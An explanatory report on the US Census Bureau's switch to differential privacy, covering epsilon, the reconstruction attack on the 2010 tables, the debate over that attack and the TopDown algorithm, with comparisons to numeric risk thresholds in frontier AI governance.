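# The US census dispute over differential privacy and its lessons for numeric AI risk thresholds

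## Differential privacy, the census and AI risk thresholds explained

Some public decisions trade one good against another, such as privacy against accurate statistics, or a technology's benefits against its dangers. An authority can try to settle the trade-off by choosing a single number. The US Census Bureau did this for the 2020 census when it adopted differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person in it. A parameter called epsilon set both how much protection people received and how much accuracy the published tables lost. The choice provoked years of argument, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent department, prohibited the method, according to the Population Reference Bureau's online guide *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*.

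Proposals to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also rely on numeric limits. These limits apply to the harm a model may be expected to cause, to its capabilities, or to the computing power used to train it. Both cases raise the question of what happens when a public trade-off is reduced to one number.

### The census and its confidentiality law

The US Constitution requires a census to determine how many seats each state holds in the House of Representatives, a process called apportionment. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Decennial Census of Population and Housing* (2026), says that the results also guide federal funding and inform policy and business decisions. States and localities use them for redistricting, the redrawing of electoral districts. Apportionment needs only state totals, but redistricting needs figures for very small places,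 where one household's answers are easiest to pick out.

The law requires residents to answer the census, and Title 13 of the US Code, the statute that governs it, protects what they report. Section 9, which the U.S. Census Bureau reproduces in *Title 13*, bars officials from using the answers for anything but statistics and from showing individual reports to anyone except sworn staff. It also forbids publishing anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's or business's data. Section 214 punishes wrongful disclosure with up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. The Bureau's public summary, *Federal Law*, gives the maximum fine as $250,000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), the general fines in Title 18, the federal criminal code, may supersede the $5,000 limit, which likely explains the difference.

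Section 9 names no method of protection and no acceptable probability of identification. That omission matters because the Bureau's two duties conflict. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (Nanayakkara and Hullman, 2024) describes them as a dual mandate to publish statistics and to keep the answers confidential. It also cites a result from theoretical computer science that any informative statistic leaks some information about the people it describes. The Bureau therefore cannot publish useful statistics without some leakage, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

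### What differential privacy guarantees

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, give the formal definition. Two datasets are neighbours if one contains exactly one more person's record than the other and they otherwise match. Let M be a publishing procedure with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

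Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where e is the constant 2.718. Either dataset can play the part of x, so the bound works in both directions. When epsilon is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε: an epsilon of 0.1 lets one person's record change the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.1 at most.

An epsilon of zero would make the two probabilities equal. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), a primer for non-technical readers, explains why that setting is unusable. If the output cannot depend on John's record, or Gertrude's, or Peter's, or anyone else's, then it cannot depend on the data at all. A useful statistic therefore needs an epsilon above zero.

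The probabilities in the definition come only from the procedure's random draws, so the guarantee does not depend on what the data look like, how much computing power an attacker has, or what other files the attacker has or may later obtain. This is differential privacy's main advantage over older techniques, whose safety depends on guesses about what an attacker knows.

The differential privacy guarantee applies to the procedure that produces a table, so nobody can verify it by inspecting the table alone. Nissim and colleagues give the example of a school that publishes a "representative" grade average of 3.5. The figure looks harmless, but if the school used only the grades of the first pupil in alphabetical order, publishing it reveals that pupil's average.

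Differential privacy also does not stop people from drawing conclusions about others. In another of the primer's examples, a study links red wine to a type of cancer. Ellen knows that her friend John drinks several glasses a night, so she infers that he runs a higher risk. She could have inferred this whether or not John took part in the study. Differential privacy limits only the extra exposure from having one's own record in the data. Some people would still call Ellen's inference a loss of privacy, but the definition does not cover it.

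### A count of seven

Suppose a city block has 7 residents over 80, including Alice. Without her record, the count would be 6. Dwork and colleagues show that a publisher can satisfy the definition by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. For a simple count, the standard deviation of this noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2/ε.

At epsilon 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The block's published figure might be 6.2 or 8.5, and 95 percent of the time it falls within 3 of the true count. At epsilon 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, and the 95 percent range runs from −23 to 37. About a quarter of the draws would give the block a negative number of elderly residents. The publisher can round the result or replace negatives with zero without weakening privacy, because anything computed from a differentially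 private output alone keeps the guarantee. However, these changes can distort the figures in other ways.

The noise limits how much a published figure can reveal about whether Alice's record is in the data. The likelihood of publishing a value t is proportional to e^(−ε|t−7|) if her record is in the data and to e^(−ε|t−6|) if it is not. The distances from t to 7 and from t to 6 never differ by more than 1, so the ratio of the two likelihoods never exceeds e^ε. For example, a published figure of 9 is 2.7 times as likely with Alice's record as without it when epsilon is 1, and 1.1 times as likely when epsilon is 0.1.

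A snooper might know about the other six residents and want to find out about Alice. By Bayes' rule, the snooper's odds after seeing the figure equal the earlier odds multiplied by that ratio. Nissim and colleagues tabulate the highest belief the snooper could reach for values of epsilon up to 1, and the same calculation works for an epsilon of 10.

| Epsilon | Largest change in odds (e^ε) | Standard deviation of the noise | A 50% belief can rise to | A 1% belief can rise to |
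|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 14 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.4 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 0.14 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At epsilon 10, the noise is so small that rounding restores the true count of 7 in more than 99 percent of draws, so this snooper learns the answer with near certainty. The permitted change in odds grows exponentially with epsilon, and going from 1 to 10 multiplies it by roughly 8,000. As a rule of thumb, Nissim and colleagues suggest an epsilon between about 0.001 and 1. The Census Bureau chose a far higher total epsilon for 2020.

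Still, the bound describes the worst case. It limits what any attacker could gain, even one who already knows every record but one. A high epsilon allows for a serious loss of privacy but does not show that a real attacker could cause one. Much of the census dispute was about how to interpret a large epsilon.

The loss of accuracy at a given epsilon also depends on the method. Dwork and colleagues compare the Laplace method with randomized response, an old survey technique in which each person gives a false answer with a set probability. With randomized response at epsilon 1, each person would answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 73 percent of the time. In a survey of 10,000 people, the estimated number of "yes" answers would then have a standard deviation of about 96. If a trusted agency instead counted the true answers and added Laplace noise once, at the same epsilon, the standard deviation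 would be 1.4.

Laplace noise also distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones, because the amount of noise depends on epsilon and not on how many people the count covers. An error of 14 is twice a count of 7 but only 0.2 percent of a count of 7,000.

### Why epsilons add up

The Census Bureau publishes many tables about the same people, and each one gives a snooper more information. Nissim and colleagues give the example of two professors at a private university. In March, one publishes an article reporting that 202 of 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000. In April, the other's article reports 201 of 3,004. Neither figure identifies anyone, but a student who reads both articles can work out that one classmate left in between and that this classmate's family is rich. The student could then find out who it was by asking around campus.

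Repeatedly publishing a count weakens the protection that noise gives, because readers can average the results. Suppose the Bureau published the count of 7 a hundred times, each time with fresh noise at epsilon 0.1. Any one figure would be off by about 14, but the average of all hundred would be off by about 1.4.

Differential privacy limits this accumulation. If one publication can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and another by at most e^ε₂, the two together can change them by at most the product, e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the epsilons add up. A hundred releases at an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of at most 10, even if the publisher picks the later ones after seeing the earlier results. Looser versions of the definition, which allow a small probability that the guarantee fails, permit tighter bounds on the total.

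The sum counts each separate use of the same person's data, not every cell in a table. If each resident falls into exactly one age group, a table of all the age groups adds only one epsilon, however many groups it has. For a group of k people, the bound becomes e^(kε), so an epsilon of 1 for one person becomes 5 for a family of five as a whole.

Because total privacy loss grows with every table, an agency that wants a meaningful guarantee has to set a ceiling in advance, called the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among the tables. With a budget of 1 and ten tables, an even split gives each table 0.1 and counts that are off by about 14. If the agency gives half the budget to one table, the error there falls to about 3, while the error in the other nine rises to about 25. The privacy proof holds for either division, so the agency has to decide on other grounds which table should be more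 accurate.

### Three kinds of AI threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts numeric limits for AI by what the number measures.

A compute threshold is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, and developers of such models must then test them, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. Developers can count these operations and even forecast them before training begins. But compute is only weakly linked to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, points out that better algorithms can make a smaller model dangerous, while some larger models have only benign abilities.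 Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to add safeguards. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies publish which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Testers can check for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk. But whether the ability leads to deaths also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared.

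A risk threshold limits harm itself, expressed as an estimated likelihood and a severity. Koessler and colleagues take their examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

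A company can use a risk threshold to set its capability thresholds. It first decides how much harm is tolerable. It then builds a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm with a number at each step, and uses it to find the capability level at which the estimated harm would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommended this indirect use in 2024 because they thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

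Risks add up across sources much as epsilons do across tables. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum. For AI, it is harder to decide which risks to include in the total. Koessler and colleagues ask whether a company should measure the added risk of its model against a world with no AI or against one that already contains its competitors' systems. If the baseline includes expected rival models, each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others. AI developers also have no shared tally of risk, whereas the Census Bureau can track its total epsilon because it controls every table it publishes from the census.

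### A proof and an estimate

Epsilon and a risk threshold are both small numbers that an institution promises not to exceed, but they differ in how anyone could tell whether it has kept the promise. Epsilon is a provable bound on an algorithm's behavior, and it holds if the software matches the mathematics. The argument about Alice and the count of 7 applies to any block, any snooper and any year, and a mathematician can check it without knowing anything about elderly residents.

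A risk threshold works only when compared with an estimate of the actual risk. Aviation regulators can make this comparison with some confidence because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has little record of past incidents, and its worst outcomes are rare events of kinds that may never have happened. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. Two competent teams could assess the same model and reach estimates a hundred times apart, with no experiment that would soon show which was closer.

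This allows a kind of gaming that epsilon largely prevents. Koessler and colleagues warn that a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, "with an added veneer of plausibility." A company can lower its estimate by changing an assumption. For a given method and set of tables, a statistical agency can lower epsilon only by adding noise, which data users will notice. An agency that finds the noise too damaging has to raise epsilon openly or publish fewer figures.

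The proof is narrow in scope, though. Epsilon limits how far one person's record can shift an attacker's odds, but it doesn't give the probability that an attacker will try or that anyone will suffer as a result. Nanayakkara and Hullman call this the difference between relative and absolute risk, and note that a large relative increase may matter little when the starting risk is tiny. Koessler and colleagues want AI thresholds stated in absolute terms for the same reason, noting that a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. In this respect epsilon is closer to a compute threshold than to a risk threshold. An institution can establish either figure exactly, but then has to argue about what it means for people. Epsilon is the stronger measure, because its bound applies to whatever harm might follow from the disclosure, while training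 compute is only correlated with danger.

### Who sets the number, who pays and who understands it

One dispute is over who should set the number. Dwork and colleagues call epsilon "a parameter chosen by policy," so the choice falls to someone other than the mathematician, but they don't say who. Experts have not produced a standard answer since. When NIST, the US government's standards institute, finished its guidelines on differential privacy in 2025, its scientist Gary Howarth said: "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." AI companies have mostly set their own limits. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the more legitimate authority, since setting a risk threshold involves judgments about the value of a life, the claims of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

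Another dispute is over who bears the burden. Noise that barely changes a city's figures can ruin those for a village or a small minority, and Howarth observes that small groups may need more noise because they stand out more. But they may also have the most to lose from exposure. Safety limits, too, affect some people more than others. US rules for oil and gas facilities, for example, set stricter risk thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI threshold can deny a useful tool to people who would never misuse it if it is too strict, or endanger people who may never have used the model if it is too loose.

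The last is about how to explain the number to the people it affects. Nanayakkara and Hullman point out that most people think of privacy as something they either have or lack. Epsilon measures it by degree, in relative terms and for the worst case. An AI risk limit of one in a million per year is easier to state, but it is hard to convey how little anyone knows about whether a model meets it.

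## Before 2018: why the Census Bureau stopped trusting its older privacy methods

The Census Bureau altered its figures to protect people's privacy long before it adopted differential privacy. It kept the older method's settings secret, so outsiders could not tell how much the method reduced accuracy or how much privacy it provided. Then the Bureau's own researchers attacked the published tables and concluded that the protection had failed.

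### Swapping and its secret settings

In the 1970 and 1980 censuses, the Bureau withheld some tables for places with few people or households. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which let it publish a full set of tables. *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2010 procedure. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist and the main architect of its move to differential privacy.

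The Bureau looked for households that stood out, such as those in census blocks with few residents or those with a member whose race was unique on the block. A block is the smallest area in census statistics, typically bounded by roads or streams. These households were the most likely to be swapped, but almost every household had some chance. The Bureau paired each selected household with one elsewhere that had the same number of people and the same number of adults, and exchanged their locations in the file. It then made all its tables from the altered file.

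Because the paired households were the same size, every block kept its total population and its number of adults, but other characteristics could change. In 2010 a White married couple lived on Liberty Island, New York, and the Census Bureau swapped their record with an Asian household's, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*.

The Bureau kept the swap rate secret because the protection depended on readers not knowing whether a record had been swapped. If readers knew the Bureau had swapped only 1 percent of households, they could be 99 percent sure that any record they traced was unaltered. Someone with good outside data might even reverse a swap. If the record on a family's block does not fit what is known about them, and a record on a nearby block fits better, the Bureau has probably swapped the two.

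Secrecy also hid how much swapping distorted the data. The published tables looked exact, and data users had no figures with which to argue that the Bureau was swapping too much or too little. Some of those figures appeared more than a decade later, in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023). This is a revised version of the paper on the failed protections, accepted by the *Harvard Data Science Review*, and it is the source of the attack results below unless another source is named. The researchers, all working as Bureau employees or contractors, found that 96.4 percent of records in the swapped file agreed with the original responses on block, sex, age band, race and Hispanic origin, but only 74.0 percent agreed in blocks with fewer than ten people. People studying those small blocks had no way of knowing that about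 a quarter of the records were wrong on at least one of these points.

Swapping does not have to be secret. *A refreshment stirred not shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) analyses a swapping method similar to the one used in 2010 in terms of differential privacy, whose guarantees hold even when the procedure is public. But this analysis came long after the Bureau had abandoned swapping for the census.

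The Bureau also assumed that tables were much safer than individual records. It released only a 10 percent sample of the swapped records and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. Yet it published tables for every block, even those with one resident, with no protection beyond the swapping. In all, it published more than 150 billion figures about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person.

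### Why too many accurate answers reveal the data

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a publisher who answers too many questions about a database too accurately reveals almost all of it.

Suppose a file holds a secret yes-or-no answer for each of 1,000 people. For any group a reader names, the publisher gives a count of the "yes" answers, with an error of at most 10. The reader then searches for a list of 1,000 answers that matches every published count to within 10. At least one such list exists, because the true answers match.

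The reader's list can be wrong about at most 40 of the 1,000 people. Some people may be marked "yes" when their true answer is "no". For this group, the list gives a "yes" count equal to the group's size, while the true count is zero. Both counts are within 10 of the same published figure, so the group has at most 20 members. By the same reasoning, at most 20 people are wrongly marked "no".

This version requires an answer for every possible group, which no publisher could supply. Dinur and Nissim also showed that answers for a manageable number of randomly chosen groups are enough if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 in this example. To prevent reconstruction, the publisher has to answer fewer questions or allow larger errors.

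Census tables do not cover random groups, but they overlap heavily. Abowd and his co-authors start with a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident in 2010. One table gave the resident's race as White, another showed a man aged 25 to 29, and a third showed that he was not Hispanic. Together they make up a complete record. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, takes slightly more work. Its tables included these figures:

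| Published table | Figures for the block |
|---|---|
| Total population | 16 |
| Race | 4 White, 12 Black |
| Hispanic origin | 0 Hispanic |
| All residents by sex and age (part) | 1 man aged 67–69; 3 women aged 55–59; 2 women aged 70–74 |
| White residents by sex and age | 1 man aged 67–69; 1 woman aged 55–59; 2 women aged 70–74 |

The block's only man aged 67 to 69 must be White, because the table of White residents includes one. Both women aged 70 to 74 must be White too, as is one of the three women aged 55 to 59. These are the block's four White residents, and everyone else is Black. Working through the remaining ages in the same way produces sixteen records, and no other set fits the tables.

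Someone who knows this man's name, address and age can now find the race on his record, even though most of his neighbours are of another race. However, the tables show only what the swapped file contained, and the Bureau may have swapped his household with another before it made the tables.

### The attack on the 2010 census

The Bureau's researchers automated this reasoning for the whole country. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census, which contained about 5 billion of the 150 billion figures. Eighteen of the tables gave counts by race, Hispanic origin, sex and age for each block. The other sixteen gave sex by single year of age for census tracts, which typically have between 1,200 and 8,000 residents.

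The researchers treated the number of people of each type on each block, such as White, non-Hispanic women aged 34, as an unknown. Every published figure is a sum of some of these unknowns. The researchers used commercial optimization software to search for whole numbers that satisfied all the sums, and kept the first solution it found. They did not try to reconstruct households or undo the swapping.

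Other solutions might fit the tables equally well, so the researchers calculated how much any two solutions could differ. The block tables give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands, so when age is grouped into those bands, solutions can differ only in race and Hispanic origin. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible. Nationally, at most 20.1 percent of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file. An attacker could repeat this calculation with public data and learn which blocks had only one solution. When the researchers left out two of the 34 tables, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million.

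Of the reconstructed records, 91.9 percent matched the original, unswapped responses on block, sex, age band, race and Hispanic origin. Only 46.6 percent matched when exact age was used instead of age band.

A reconstructed record has no name. To simulate re-identification, the researchers matched the records by block, sex and age to a file of named people, and copied each record's race and Hispanic origin to the person it matched. They then checked the result against that person's real census response.

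They did this with two files. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four commercial vendors around 2010. Of its 286.7 million usable records, 166.1 million had a match, and the check confirmed 68.5 million of those, or 41.2 percent. Many of the failures came from the vendors' errors about who lived where. Even the original census records, without any swapping, would have given a rate of only 49.4 percent.

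The other file represented an attacker with excellent data. It held the identities, blocks, sexes and ages of 276.0 million people, taken from the census itself. This time 267.8 million records matched, and the check confirmed 208.5 million, or 77.9 percent of the matches. The Bureau had published lower figures from earlier versions of the experiment. For example, *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) quotes a claim that 179 million people, about 58 percent of the population, were re-identified.

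### Would guessing do as well?

Ruggles and Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021) that the Bureau had never compared its results with random guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, in line with national figures. They then drew new combinations of age and sex at random, searched for each one on each block, and found a match in 52.6 percent of cases. Assigning everyone the most common race and Hispanic origin on their block is right 77.8 percent of the time, so combining this method with random guesses of age and sex would match someone on all four characteristics in about 40.9 percent of cases. The Bureau's match rate at the time was 46.48 percent, using exact ages.

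Ruggles and Van Riper also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. Reconstruction should work best where there are few people, but chance matches are more common where there are many. In another Bureau test, swapping half of all households with households on other blocks reduced the match rate only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent. The Bureau concluded that swapping gave little protection. Ruggles and Van Riper thought it more likely that most of the matches had been due to chance.

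But their simulation overstates how well guessing works. It counts a hit whenever anyone on the block has the right age and sex, so ten copies of one invented record could all match the same woman. Abowd and colleagues allow each real person to match only once. An attacker also doesn't need to guess age bands, because the tables give them exactly. Even in the simulation, guesses got age and sex right in just 2.6 percent of cases in blocks with fewer than ten people, while the Bureau's reconstruction matched on all four characteristics in those blocks just over 20 percent of the time.

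The comparison with simply guessing race is harder to dismiss. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, assigned each person the majority race of their block and called this ordinary inference of the kind census data are meant to support. Abowd and colleagues accept that this method does about as well as their attack for the population as a whole. With the commercial file, guessing did slightly better, with 76.3 million correct answers compared with the attack's 68.5 million.

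They reply that the national total is the wrong test. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents described themselves as White in 2020. A stranger who guesses that a resident is White will usually be right, whether or not that resident answered the census. As in differential privacy, only what a reader learns from the person's own record counts as a disclosure. On a block of nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing the most common race is right for nine people and wrong for the tenth. If an attacker correctly infers the tenth person's race from the tables, the information came from that person's own answer. Estimates of AI risk depend on a similar choice of baseline.

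The researchers therefore picked out the 3.4 million people who lived in blocks with only one possible reconstruction, were the only ones on their block of their sex and age band, and had a different race or Hispanic origin from the most common on their block. The table shows how often each method correctly identified their race and Hispanic origin when the attacker had the high-quality file.

| Method | Everyone | The 3.4 million most exposed people |
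|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's mix | 66.3% | 20.2% |

This largely answers the objection about chance, but the 95 percent applies only to the 2.4 million people in the group for whom the attack found a match. The attack was right about 2.3 million of them, or 68 percent of the whole group. Swapping had apparently hidden most of the others. With the commercial file, the rate for such people was also about 95 percent, but the researchers counted only records that placed the person on the correct block, and an outside attacker would not know which records those were. The researchers also used people's true answers to decide who belonged in the group, so the rate does not exactly measure how confident an attacker could be in a given record.

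Muralidhar objected that many reconstructions can fit the same tables and attach different identities to the same records, so a match based on one of them proves little. The calculation of how far reconstructions can differ removes this problem for the 97 million people in exact blocks when ages are grouped into bands. The objection is still fair for exact ages and for the other blocks.

*Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*, a 2023 commentary by Keller and Abowd, rejected the idea that an attack must recover the entire database to matter. They argued that an attacker who can recover some records and tell which ones are right already threatens the people in them. Ruggles and Van Riper had argued that an intruder could not tell which records were right. In a reply to a critic, Ruggles added that a private investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed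 data were wrong.

The commentary accompanied *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics*, in which Dick, Dwork and colleagues tested this. They ran a randomized reconstruction many times on one tract from each state and ranked the records by how often they reappeared. They then took the top-ranked records, half as many as the tract had distinct records, and found that more than 90 percent were right when the block was ignored. Guesses from county, state or national data did much worse. Guesses from a random half of the tract's own records did better, until the researchers gave the attack the same information. An investigator could therefore work down from the top of the list and ignore the rest. The Bureau had made the records synthetically to resemble the 2010 census, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't measure the exposure of real respondents.

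### Disclosure and harm

The attack shows that the 2010 tables disclosed some people's answers. It doesn't show that anyone was harmed, but Section 9 applies either way. In the first version of their paper, Abowd and colleagues say harm is a legitimate question but separate from these legal requirements. They give a mild example, in which redistricting experts and local demographers, who keep databases of named residents, could use the tables to fill in a person's race without consent.

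Ruggles and Van Riper consider a malicious attack implausible. The census asks only a few basic questions, and other sources, such as voter and property records, often hold the same information. The simulated attacker also had to already know a person's address, sex and age, and learned only their race and Hispanic origin. But an attack may take less effort than they suggest. Dick and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary desktop computer, and anyone can work out a block as small as the one in Yankton by hand.

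The Bureau's researchers say they used race only as an example. Other tables could reveal that a couple is of the same sex, that a child is adopted or that a household has more people than its lease allows. Revealing these facts could do more harm than revealing race, but the researchers did not reconstruct households, so their experiment doesn't show how often such facts could be recovered. Dick and colleagues recall that census data helped the government find Japanese Americans for internment during the Second World War, which is the worst known misuse of the data and did not involve reconstruction.

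Keller and Abowd compare the tables to software with a newly discovered security hole, which a responsible organization fixes before a hacker uses it. The comparison is a good reason to act before anyone is harmed. It helps less in deciding how much accuracy to give up, because a software fix usually causes users little trouble, whereas noise makes every user's figures less accurate. There is strong evidence that the 2010 method failed to give a minority of residents the confidentiality they were promised, but nobody had measured how many of them were likely to be harmed.

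### The decision to change

The Bureau had already used differential privacy on a smaller scale. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) points out that the Bureau's OnTheMap service, which shows where people live and work, has used the method for commuting data since 2008. Using it for the census was a much larger step, because census tables served far more purposes and their users were accustomed to figures that looked exact.

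Experiments with alternatives for the census began in 2016, and the Bureau chose differential privacy in 2018. Abowd and colleagues write that this decision was based only on the reconstruction results available at the time. The first re-identification results came in 2019.

Researchers also tested whether stronger versions of the old methods would have worked. When they swapped 5 percent of households in the 2010 data, about 97 percent of the attack's matches in the most exposed group were correct. Swapping 50 percent reduced this to about 78 percent, but made most statistics far less accurate than those the Bureau published for 2020. With the 2020 system, the rate was about 22 percent, close to that of a random guess. Using the 1980 suppression rules would have removed up to 88 percent of the block tables needed for redistricting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to swapping because the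 5 percent test, unlike the real 2010 procedure, did not concentrate on small blocks. A better-targeted version might have done better.

Francis reports that Ruggles and colleagues argued as early as 2018 that the reconstruction was not very effective and that the new system was unnecessary. Ruggles and Van Riper note that the only public documentation of the reconstruction was in tweets and presentation slides until April 2021, when a lawsuit led the Bureau to release a fuller description.

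The Bureau therefore had to choose an epsilon without an agreed estimate of the risk it was meant to reduce. People who believed the old tables exposed millions of people had reason to accept a good deal of noise, while those who thought the matches were mostly luck thought no loss of accuracy was justified.

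## 2018 to 2021: how the 2020 census system worked and what its epsilon guaranteed

The Census Bureau replaced swapping with the TopDown algorithm, which adds random noise to counts at every level from the nation to the block and then adjusts the results until they look like ordinary census tables. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used for the redistricting file, which the Bureau published in August 2021. The file has six tables for every block: race, Hispanic origin by race, the same two tables for adults only, the population of group quarters (such as prisons, dormitories and nursing homes), and the number of occupied and vacant homes.

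### From the nation down to the block

For the person tables, the algorithm sorts residents by type of residence (8 kinds), voting age (2), Hispanic origin (2) and race (63 combinations), which makes 2,016 types of person. Each type has a cell in each of the about 5.9 million blocks that could have residents, so about 331 million people are spread over 11.9 billion cells, nearly all of them empty.

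In the first stage, the algorithm takes counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) and blocks. At each of these six levels it counts the whole population, the adults, the people of each race and combinations of these, up to all 2,016 types. It adds separate random noise to each count, drawn from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. An earlier version used a distribution that produced large errors more often. The Bureau switched after tests showed that the bell curve gave more accurate tables for a comparable privacy budget.

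The noisy counts for a state's counties do not add up to the state's noisy count, and some counts are negative. The second stage, called post-processing, corrects these problems from the top down. The algorithm first finds the non-negative national figures that best fit the noisy national counts, giving the most weight to the counts with the least noise. It rounds these figures to whole numbers and keeps them unchanged from then on. It then does the same for the states, which must add up to the national figures, then for the counties in each state, and so on down to the blocks. The result is a list with one artificial record for each person and each home. The Bureau makes all the tables from this list, so they agree with each other.

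Adding noise only to the blocks and summing them for larger places would be simpler, but Abowd and colleagues show that the errors would accumulate in large totals. Suppose the only statistic is total population, and the budget allows noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every block. Across 5.9 million blocks, the errors add up to a standard deviation of about 2,400 in the national total. If the same budget is split equally among the six levels, the noise in every count, including the national one, has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Splitting the budget therefore makes blocks somewhat less accurate and everything much larger than a block far more accurate.

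The method gives more accurate counts for places that match a unit in this hierarchy. Many cities and tribal areas do not, so the algorithm has to calculate their counts by adding and subtracting pieces, each with its own noise. The Navajo Nation, for example, covers parts of many counties in three states. The Bureau therefore split each state that has tribal land into a tribal part and a remainder, and treated both like states. It also redrew the block groups for internal use, making about 410,000 from the standard 240,000, so that towns and other local governments could be put together from fewer pieces.

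### Figures published without noise

The Bureau exempted three sets of figures, which it calls invariants, from noise: the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico; the number of housing units in each block; and the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block. The state totals determine apportionment. The other two sets describe buildings, and the Bureau already shares such counts with local officials who help it keep its address list up to date. The Bureau still added noise to the number of people living in those buildings.

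This mixture of exact and noisy figures can produce strange results. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* gives the example of a house with 14 residents in the published data but five or fewer in reality. The Census Bureau also processed people and homes separately, so the published data can show more occupied households than people in a small area, as the Population Reference Bureau's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* warns.

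Because of the exemptions, the privacy guarantee does not cover everything the Bureau published. Publishing a figure without noise amounts to giving it an infinite epsilon, and the Bureau leaves these invariants out of its accounting. The exact population of a state, however, reveals little about anyone in it. Staff also compared the finished records with the confidential ones to look for serious errors. They found none, but Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that this check did not strictly follow the rules of formal privacy.

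### Why post-processing biases small counts

The algorithm introduces bias when it removes negative numbers. The noise alone is unbiased, because it is as likely to raise a count as to lower it. Suppose a block has no residents and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Half the draws are negative and become zero, while the positive draws stay the same, so the empty block gains about 4 residents on average. Ten such blocks gain about 40, but the total for the block group is already fixed, so the algorithm has to subtract the extra people from blocks that have residents.

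The Bureau ran the final system on the 2010 census, where it could compare the output with the confidential counts. The system added an average of 2.7 people to blocks with no residents. The median error was +1 person for blocks with one to nine residents and −5 for those with 100 to 999. The system removed at least 26 people from half of the blocks with 1,000 or more residents.

The same thing happens with race. Where almost everyone belongs to one group, most race cells are empty and can only gain people. In the test, block groups in the least racially mixed fifth gained 1.7 residents on average, and those in the most mixed fifth lost 2.9.

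Abowd and colleagues attribute this bias to the requirement to produce whole, non-negative records, and they note that swapping and suppression can cause similar distortions. They reduced the bias by having the algorithm set an area's total population before filling in the details. Without this step, the least mixed fifth of tracts would have gained 0.34 people on average instead of 0.07. But the Bureau did not use this step for blocks, where the bias is worst.

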